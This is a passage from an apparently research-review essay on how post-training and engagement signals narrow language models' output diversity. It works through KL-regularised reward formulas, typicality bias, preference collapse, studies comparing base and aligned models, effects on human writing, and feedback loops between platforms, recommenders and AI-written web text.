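Reinforcement learning has no such limit built in. As Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, a model that simply maximises its average reward ends up with all its probability on the best-scoring output. In the example, it would give only warm answers. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence from the starting model, the same penalty that Gao and colleagues tested against over-optimisation. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the new model's and r(y) for the reward. Training then aims to maximise

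Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out how to find the best π. The new probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

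Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The constant only makes the probabilities sum to 1. It cancels when one compares two answers, A and B:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The next table applies the formula to the three styles, with the thumbs-up rate as the reward.

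| β | Plain | Warm | Dissenting | Entropy (nats) | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 | 10.4% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 41% | 12% | 0.98 | 11.2% |
| 0.02 | 18% | 81% | 1% | 0.53 | 13.2% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 97% | 0.02% | 0.14 | 13.9% |

When β is small, modest differences in reward become very large differences in probability. Warm answers lead plain ones by 0.04 in reward. At β = 0.1 this multiplies the odds of a warm answer over a plain one by about 1.5, and at β = 0.01 by about 55. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as an example of a low setting, where the factor would be e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷. They conclude that the collapse comes from the objective, not from a failure of the training algorithm. The objective has a narrow optimum, so even an algorithm that finds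 it perfectly will collapse.

The last step in the table, reducing β from 0.02 to 0.01, raises the thumbs-up rate by only 0.7 percentage points but makes dissenting answers about 45 times rarer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any β above zero, every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse (concentration on a few outputs). The proof is correct, but at β = 0.01 a user would see a dissenting answer about once in 4,600 replies, which is practically never. A larger β preserves more variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy in training.

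Training on approved answers is closely related to reinforcement learning. The earlier round of selection multiplied each answer's probability by its thumbs-up rate. The formula gives the same result when β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of that rate. Several rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning with the same reward and a smaller β.

Korbak and Perez show that the formula is a form of Bayesian updating, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. Narrowing seems reasonable when a question has one right answer, since more evidence should make one more certain. It is less reasonable for tone, because warm and plain answers can both be right, and more evidence that most people like warmth doesn't show that everyone does.

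### A preference for familiar text

So far, the reward has reflected only how much people liked each style. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour text simply because it is familiar. They call this typicality bias, and relate it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and trust what is easy to process. They use a pretrained model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is, so the reward becomes

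r(y) = true reward + α log π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. When this goes into the formula for the optimum, the extra term becomes exp((α/β) log π₀(y)), which is π₀(y) to the power α/β. Combining it with the π₀(y) already there gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward/β)

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. If α/β is 1 and the true rewards are equal, the formula squares the starting shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. After rescaling, they become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85. With α/β at 4, plain answers would reach 92%. Their share grows because they were already the most common, even though nobody thought they were better. This bias therefore matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many different answers are about equally good.

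To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal scores for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimated size of the bias, α, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the pretrained model used to measure typicality, with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42–47% higher odds of being rated more helpful, which would raise an even chance to about 59%.

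These estimates can't go straight into the exponent, because the researchers measured typicality by the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If all responses are 100 tokens long, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale is only 0.0057 on the whole-response scale. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, not 6.7. The evidence that the bias exists is fairly strong, but how much narrowing it causes is much less certain than the formula might suggest.

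Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets and found that the preferred response was the more typical one 4–12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because they could not match the responses for correctness, and correct answers may be more typical. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 judged the responses instead of a person. None of the five datasets consists of thumbs-ups from a live chatbot, so we can't tell from them whether users share the bias. Users who ask for a tenth joke may like familiar answers less than a paid rater who sees each prompt once.

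If users do share the typicality bias, more data would not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can contain this bias, since it is part of what people prefer. The paper also finds that mode collapse is not inevitable. Depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can be more varied than the target, and fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety.

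### How one reward erases minority tastes

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it "preference collapse" when training makes a model virtually disregard minority preferences. In their simplest case, which has no penalty, if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, the first gets a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises reward will give it every time.

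With a penalty, the outcome depends on β. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators who prefer direct responses and 40% who prefer nuanced caveats. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often, the optimum is

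| β | Direct | With caveats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

Only β = 1 reproduces people's preferences, and only because the starting model was evenly balanced. Xiao and colleagues show that otherwise the starting model's bias carries over, even if the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. With β still at 1, a starting model that was direct 90% of the time would become direct 93% of the time. One that was direct 10% of the time would reach only 14%, so the majority, who prefer direct answers, would lose out.

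In tests on a Llama 2 model, the starting model often gave one of two sampled responses a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because a response's probability shrinks with every added token. Comparing single responses in this way may exaggerate the danger of losing opinions and styles. A viewpoint's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that express it, so a viewpoint can be common even if each long response expressing it is very improbable.

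Always answering directly suits 60% of users. A model that reproduces the 60/40 split at random, regardless of who is asking, gives users the kind of response they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training that maximises average approval therefore favours dropping the minority style. Keeping both styles is useful only if the model can identify which users want caveats, in which case it could suit everyone.

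A single reward model can't make that distinction if its input contains nothing about the user. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when developers fit one reward model to many people's pooled comparisons, it ranks answers by Borda count, which is the probability that an answer beats another, averaged over all the alternatives. The count reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them.

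Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the grant comes up and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant adds an average of 1.2 points per user, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

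A model can ignore a minority's preferences even when they don't conflict with the majority's. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to construct a majority that wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, and a minority that wanted concise text and hardly cared whether it was positive. A model trained on one reward pooled across both groups wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness, although short, positive text would have suited everyone. The researchers also prove that such a model must fall short of the best model for a given group by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group's share of the population falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

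A classifier that predicts thumbs-ups averages over people in the same way. In the first example, dissenting answers earned a thumbs-up 6% of the time. That could mean that everyone likes them occasionally, or that 6% of users like them every time and the rest never do. The classifier predicts the same rate in both cases, but in the second, removing dissenting answers takes away the only kind those users reliably approve of.

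### When narrowing is welcome, and when it need not happen

Some variety is error. Suppose a model answering a mathematics problem writes each of two valid proofs 25% of the time and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten wrong answers. After training, it writes each proof 47.5% of the time. The effective number of answers has dropped from 8.9 to 2.6, but the two proofs are still equally common and only the wrong answers have become rarer. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes the formal argument that a fall in entropy caused by higher accuracy need not mean less diversity among correct responses. Most people would also want less variety from a model that sometimes helps with a dangerous request and sometimes refuses.

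Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. They estimate that real narrowing accounted for 38% of the loss on one set of programming problems and 83% on a set of instructions with checkable requirements. Developers can't use a thumbs-up to run the same test on a poem or a condolence letter, so they can't easily tell how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

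Narrowing that helps on some problems can spread to others where it does harm. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems reduced the number of different answers even on problems the model had not yet solved, where trying other answers would have been useful.

Selection need not narrow the choice among answers that people like equally. In the penalised formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. This preserves variety that the starting model already had, but as GX-Chen and colleagues note, it also keeps a good answer rare if it was rare at the start.

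Actual training may treat equally liked answers less evenly than the formula does. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how a model changes during training that maximises reward without a penalty. They find that the update for each answer is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. If plain and warm answers both earned a thumbs-up 12% of the time and dissenting ones 6%, plain and warm answers would have the same advantage, but plain answers would get a larger update because the model writes them more often. Their lead over warm answers would grow even though users liked both equally. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop that ends with a single winner. Between equally good answers, the drift is slower than this description suggests, because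 their advantage shrinks towards zero as the worse answers disappear.

To remedy this, they divide each answer's reward by how often the model gives it, which makes the final shares proportional to the rewards. With the original thumbs-up rates of 10%, 14% and 6%, the three styles would end up at 33%, 47% and 20%. Dissenting answers would keep their share, and entropy would be 1.04 nats, slightly higher than before training. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly raise the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives.

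Favouring rare answers works only if the reward gives the bad ones low scores, because most possible strings of text are rare and meaningless. Xiao and colleagues encountered this problem when they replaced the usual penalty with one designed to reproduce people's preferences exactly. A small model trained this way wrote unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. They then applied the new penalty only to responses that had a reasonably high probability under the starting model. On a Llama 2 model, this brought the balance between responses closer to the reward model's preferences, but entropy by their measure was 0.79, lower than the 1.05 under the usual penalty.

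## Have models' outputs become narrower, and is engagement the cause?

In most measurements, assistants' outputs vary less than those of the base models they came from, particularly in meaning. The comparison with human writing is less clear, and some recent studies find no narrowing. Engagement is only one of several possible causes, since researchers have found large losses of variety in models whose post-training used no reactions from live users.

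### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

In an early careful comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on existing summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons by contracted annotators. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

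After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but a third measure, of logical relations such as contradiction, hardly changed. Summaries of different posts became only slightly more alike. The researchers also used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, which did not reduce the variety of wording or meaning across posts. The reward model's scores alone therefore can't explain the loss of variety across posts, which seems to depend on the reinforcement learning itself.

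The summaries were less diverse after reinforcement learning, but GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated them higher. The researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity on a second task, which involved following general instructions. They suspect that their measures work better on short texts than on long ones.

In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries of the same post, although according to the formula for the ideal result of training, it should preserve more variety. The results of real training runs may differ from that ideal.

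### Base models and assistants

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it on tasks where being predictable is a handicap. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models produced 7 far too often, and Meta's own version produced it most of the time. The base model also produced 7 too often, but only slightly.

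The models then played rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for models with 70 billion parameters. Tülu 3 is an openly documented post-training recipe with a separate model for each stage.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
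| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, after preference optimisation | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the damage in one game, and preference optimisation caused most of it in the other. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of the Tülu recipe, made little difference in either.

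The assistants did better when asked for ten random numbers in a row. The large Tülu models spread their numbers more evenly than the base model, but partly because they avoided repeats, which a truly random sequence usually contains. In a small evaluation, human judges rated the base models' poems the most original but tended to find the assistants' poems more pleasant.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

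Those tests compare a model with its own earlier stages. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also examined whether different companies' models give similar replies. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. Their main results cover 25 of the models. They used embeddings to measure how similar the replies were, on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical texts score 1.

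For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's replies to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most replies compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

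Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as their reference. But any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

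Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified ideas. Among all pairs of replies to the same request, Jiang and colleagues found 61% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So replies do converge, but a score above 0.8 is much weaker evidence of repetition than it first appears.

The finding about the river metaphor still holds despite this criticism. The metaphor appeared in 90% of the original replies that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, and in 81% of replies from 15 newer models. The weaver metaphor appeared in only 3% of the original replies, so the second group was largely an artefact of how the first study displayed its data. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

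Models might compare time to a river so often because human writers have done so since antiquity. Neither team measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of answers online, but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Are models less varied than people?

*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, compared models with human texts and found every model more diverse than its human reference. The benchmark covers surface features of style, so this result is compatible with a narrowing of ideas. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found that post-training can make a model's wording more varied while making its meaning less varied. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a similar pattern, in which instruction tuning increased the variety of vocabulary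 but reduced that of sentence structure and meaning. The pattern is not universal, because *SlopBench* cites a study that found less varied vocabulary in instruction-tuned models.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found the opposite for teaching materials. It compared models' output on two educational tasks with material by human experts. The experts' range was limited, but the models' range was even narrower. Prompts and training meant to increase diversity raised the diversity scores, but they also concentrated the output further on teaching practices that the models already overused.

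Variety also has little value if most of it is nonsense. If a base model writes ten stories with ten plots but only three make sense, and an assistant writes ten competent stories with five plots, the assistant offers more usable plots. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) for the similar finding that models trained on preferences keep more diversity among high-quality outputs.

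### What happens to people's own work

Even if models are narrow, the work of people who use them for ideas might not be. Doshi and Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) by having 293 people each write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned the writers to one of three groups, which could get no ideas, one idea, or up to five ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

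| Compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as suitability for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Writers who scored as less creative on a word-association test gained the most from GPT-4's ideas. With five ideas available, their stories were rated about as highly as those of the most creative writers, who gained little. Writers with access to GPT-4 also wrote stories about 5% more similar to its ideas, so they seem to have stayed close to the starting point it gave them.

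The increases in similarity equal 11% and 9% of the range of scores for stories by unaided writers, which was only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off using the model but readers get a narrower set of stories. All the ideas came from one model, so writers who used several might have produced a more varied set. The similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues found suggests that the gain would be limited.

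Karouzos and colleagues cite research in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas. *SlopBench* describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that writing assistants made texts more uniform in complexity and weakened the traits that identify individual authors. Padmakumar and He's study is the most informative about the cause. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, they found that essays written with a post-trained model were less varied in meaning than essays written with a base model. This suggests that the effect comes partly from post-training, not just from using a model.

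*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) mostly finds no homogenisation in 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, by 19% on one measure, and the variation in sentence length hardly changed. Papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those of the preceding decade. But that rise began three conferences before any authors could have used AI writing tools, and the 2026 papers returned to the historical range.

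These results are evidence against a large loss of variety in academic prose. They don't directly contradict Doshi and Hauser, because the measures concern wording, and researchers choose their own topics and revise their papers in response to reviewers. The field may also have broadened at the same time for other reasons.

### Possible causes

#### Pretraining text

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn to converge during pretraining and that post-training only reveals it. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. Although none of those 30 concerned the five topics in their test, the model still favoured one comparison for four of them.

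The researchers then added a single metaphor for each topic. When the model already favoured the comparison, one example raised its share of the model's answers to between 48% and 92%, but one example of a bizarre comparison had no effect. For instance, after training on a metaphor that likened time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers. The model began to use an odd metaphor only after training on five to seven copies of it.

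They could also make base models converge without further training. Asked to complete a plain sentence about time, the Llama base model gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its answers involved a river. With the same prompt, two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers.

This is good evidence that the favourites exist before post-training, at least for metaphors. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining text, so they can't say where the favourites come from. Recent web text contains a lot of writing by earlier chatbots, and a cheerful offer of help in the prompt may lead a base model to imitate that writing. Some developers select pretraining text partly by Reddit votes, so engagement could be a cause even if the favourites come from pretraining.

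#### Supervised examples and synthetic data

Karouzos and colleagues studied the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
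| Reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The direct model started from the reasoning model's supervised version, then learned from a broader set of sources and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. The source of synthetic examples seems to matter a great deal, although the two training sets also differed in other ways, including whether they contained written reasoning. Turning off the reasoning when the model was used did not restore the variety.

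The models in the third row, which skipped the first two stages, kept their variety partly because they had changed little. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, while the other two won more than 97% of such comparisons. The third row is therefore weak evidence that developers should skip those stages.

#### Annotators' preferences

Kirk and colleagues isolate this cause most directly, because their two versions shared the same supervised training and differed in the reinforcement learning that followed. Raters' preference for familiar text could explain part of the loss of variety. In Fortier and colleagues' tests of Tülu and Olmo models, by contrast, most of the similarity was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added little.

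The order of the training stages may explain some of this disagreement. If a model has already lost most of its variety before preference training, as the Olmo reasoning model had, that training has little left to remove. Results also depend on how variety is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of finished outputs.

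#### Product instructions

Companies can add instructions to a user's message without the user seeing them. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much wording matters, though not with any company's real instructions. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of variety across all the models' replies. Among the replies the researchers could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Instructions can evidently change how often a model uses its most common idea, but it's less clear that they lead it to produce new ones.

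#### Users' engagement

Most evidence of narrowing concerns training on supervised examples and on the preferences of annotators, or of AI judges used in their place. The direct evidence on engagement is mainly about tone and stock phrases in commercial products. Han and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of engagement, because they varied only the weight on predicted hearts. The extra cheerfulness and goodbyes make replies to different prompts sound more alike, but they don't show whether the model expresses fewer ideas or opinions.

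The stock phrases of Meta's AI characters are weaker evidence, because the main reward in their training came from annotators' comparisons.

The Olmo results show that a model can lose most of its variety without any post-training on live users' reactions. Narrowing therefore doesn't require engagement signals, though they may well add to it. Selecting on engagement could also make competing products more alike if their users enjoy the same things, but Jiang and colleagues suggest simpler explanations for the similarity between models, such as shared data sources and training on other models' output.

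### Do chatbots pull people towards the mainstream?

Narrowing may also affect opinions. People often blame engagement ranking on social media for pushing users to extremes. In March 2026, Burn-Murdoch argued in a Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, that chatbots have the opposite effect. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, chatbots in the analysis discussed 61 political and social topics with simulated users, half of whom had a background based on real Americans' beliefs.

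On average, every chatbot steered people with extreme views towards more moderate positions, closer to those of experts, even when it had information about the user's politics. The positions Grok steered people towards were right of centre, while those of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek were left of centre. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about vaccines or rigged elections, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

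Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) summarises the commercial explanation. Social media companies profit from attention and can blame users for what they post. AI companies are responsible for their models' mistakes and sell to customers who often want facts for business decisions. Dan Williams, a writer quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), similarly argues that language models shift influence back towards experts.

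UnHerd (2026) called the Financial Times analysis "at best, questionable" because of its methods. Its simulated users can show which way a chatbot leans but not whether real people change their minds. Its social media data describe who posts, and people with extreme views may post more under any ranking system. Milli and colleagues provide better evidence about ranking. They found that Twitter's algorithm amplified anger and hostility compared with a chronological feed.

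The contrast may also have little to do with engagement signals themselves. A feed ranks posts separately for each user, so it can show each fringe group its own material. Training one model on everyone's pooled reactions tends to favour what the majority likes, which is often a mainstream view. Personalisation could weaken this effect, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree more with users when given descriptions of them. *AI Pandering* (2026) sets out an audit of whether ChatGPT and Grok present different political realities to users with different politics.

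#### Is convergence on accurate answers a harm?

If chatbots agree that vaccines don't cause autism, the lack of variety is an advantage. But agreement carries a risk when the answer is wrong. Suppose someone asks three independent advisers, each of whom is right 80% of the time. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, and all three will be wrong on fewer than 1% of questions. A single chatbot that is right 95% of the time would give better answers on average. But on the other 5% of questions, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake, and nobody in the group has reason to notice.

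The case for convergence is weaker where experts' views include value judgements. Evidence can help decide how much tax people should pay, but it can't settle how to weigh fairness against growth. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, the Olmo reasoning model lost 79% of its variety on questions about common misconceptions and 78% on contested topics. Losing variety on misconceptions may be welcome if the remaining answers are true, but the loss on contested topics is harder to defend. The model's replies on those topics still often contradicted each other, though, so its range of opinions may have shrunk less than its range of phrasing.

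People may benefit from different explanations even when only one conclusion is correct. This applies to the study of teaching materials, since lessons can all be accurate and still rely on the same few methods.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test whether engagement narrows a model more than other kinds of approval by training copies of the same model on different judgements of the same replies. One copy would learn from what users did at the time, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the chat. Another would learn from paid annotators' comparisons. A third would learn from the same users' judgements a week later, after they had seen how the advice worked out and read an alternative reply. Using the same people for the first and third copies would separate the effect of reflection from the effect of who gives the feedback.

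The training would have to be equally strong in each case, and using the same KL penalty would not ensure that. Kirk and colleagues set β at 0.05. If training reached its theoretical optimum at that value, a small lead of 0.04 in the probability of a thumbs-up would multiply the odds of the better reply by about 2.2, while a small lead of 0.25 points on an annotator reward model would multiply them by about 148. The researchers should instead compare the copies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, preferably at several distances. Another copy, trained to the same distance on random scores, would show how much variety is lost regardless of the signal.

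They would then measure diversity within prompts, across prompts and across users, separately for wording, ideas and opinions. Readers would rate the replies so that a loss of bad answers didn't count as narrowing. People would also write their own answers under supervision, which would provide the missing human baseline.

If all the copies trained on real judgements lost about the same amount of variety, and more than the copy trained on random scores, the cause would be selection for approval in general. If the copy trained on engagement lost more than the others, the cause would be the engagement signal itself, and replacing it with reflective judgements should help. But the starting model must still have variety to lose. If the researchers started with a model like the Olmo reasoning model, which had already lost 62% of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, the copies might look equally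 narrow whatever signal they were trained on.

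## Do platform engagement and model output shape each other?

Engagement signals and model output could reinforce each other in a loop. A platform ranks posts by engagement, and people and models write more of what ranks well. Developers train new models on those posts, and the new models write more posts like them. Researchers have studied each step separately, in different systems and with different methods, but nobody has measured the whole loop.

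| Link | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms rank content by engagement | Observation | Strong |
| Ranking narrows what people consume | Theory and simulation; observations disagree | Weak to moderate |
| Writers and models produce what ranks well | Observation on a chatbot voting site; simulation elsewhere | Moderate for chatbots, weak for posts |
| The result becomes training data | Observation | Strong for AI text in general, weak for popular AI text |
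| New models produce more of it | Proofs and small experiments | Strong under the stated assumptions, untested at full scale |

### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

Position bias can build up when a recommender retrains on choices it has already influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), with 100 users who each chose one item per round. The users' tastes never changed, but their choices depended partly on an item's place in the list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to them more than six times as much.

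To measure how alike two users were, the researchers divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one had consumed. If two people have each watched 90 films, with 30 in common, the result is 30/150, or 0.2. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices anyway, so the researchers compared each recommender with an ideal one that knew every item's true value to every user.

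In the study, recommenders trained only once made users slightly more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the effect soon faded. When the recommenders retrained every round on data they had already influenced, users kept becoming more alike without a matching gain in value. This happened whether the recommender used popularity, item descriptions, friends' choices or patterns in past behaviour. Users who got the least value relative to the ideal recommender had generally become most like their nearest neighbour.

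The simulation may understate how much recommenders help people. Its users already knew about 98% of each item's value to them, so recommendations could add little to what they knew and could mainly distort their choices.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also lets users' tastes change. In its simulation, a click can raise a user's interest in an item by a small step, and seeing the item without clicking then lowers it by the same step. A user whose interest is 1 clicks 73% of the time, so their interest tends to rise, while a user at −1 clicks only 27% of the time and tends to lose interest. The researchers prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest will eventually move past any limit if the platform never stops showing the item.

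In this theory, the recommender affects only how fast a user's interests narrow. A recommender that knew those interests perfectly and always showed the top five items narrowed them faster than one that was still learning. Random recommendations also narrowed them, but slowly. The platform can prevent the narrowing only if its supply of new items grows at least in proportion to time, so that it doesn't have to keep showing the same ones.

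This model leaves out the fact that real users get bored, and findings from real platforms are mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens, where both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time, and a Facebook study in which people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

A growing supply of items helps only if the new ones differ from the old. If writers and models fill the platform with imitations of what already ranks well, users will see new posts but not much variety.

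### Do writers and models supply what ranks well?

Chaney and colleagues point out that companies such as Amazon and Netflix now produce content based on what their customers watch, so a recommender can change what exists as well as what people see. El and Zou showed in simulation that language models can learn to win over an audience. On real platforms, researchers have mostly measured how much AI-written text there is, which doesn't show whether people generated it to attract engagement.

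*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites research that found a sharp rise in AI-written posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit after ChatGPT launched. For *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran AI detectors on 274,411 Reddit posts and 223,775 comments. The share of AI-written posts rose only 2–3 percentage points more in communities where people seek information than in hobby communities. This figure is the difference between two increases, so the total share of AI-written posts could be much higher.

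Neither result shows whether AI-written posts get more votes than human ones, and neither covers X. Zhang and colleagues found mixed results for forum answers. Annotators often preferred the models' answers, but forum users favoured a different kind of writing when they voted.

Models can also affect a platform without posting on it. Google began showing AI summaries above its search results to all American users in May 2024. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) tracked 105,012 Reddit communities and found that comments and commenters increased afterward in ordinary communities, while activity in adult ones stayed flat or fell slightly. The two groups differ in many ways, so something else may explain the gap. If the summaries did cause it, model output led to more human conversation, which would add new human text to the feedback loop between platforms and models.

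### How much AI text could return to training

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurement of AI text on the web. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the archive from which developers take much of their pretraining text, and corrected for AI detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. A page counts even if a model only edited it, so the 24% is not the share of words that models wrote.

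The AI text is mostly on less prominent sites. On the few hundred domains with the best connections to other well-connected domains, 11.6% of pages contained it, compared with 27.5% on the least connected domains. Almost four fifths of the increase came from the two least connected groups, which are largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

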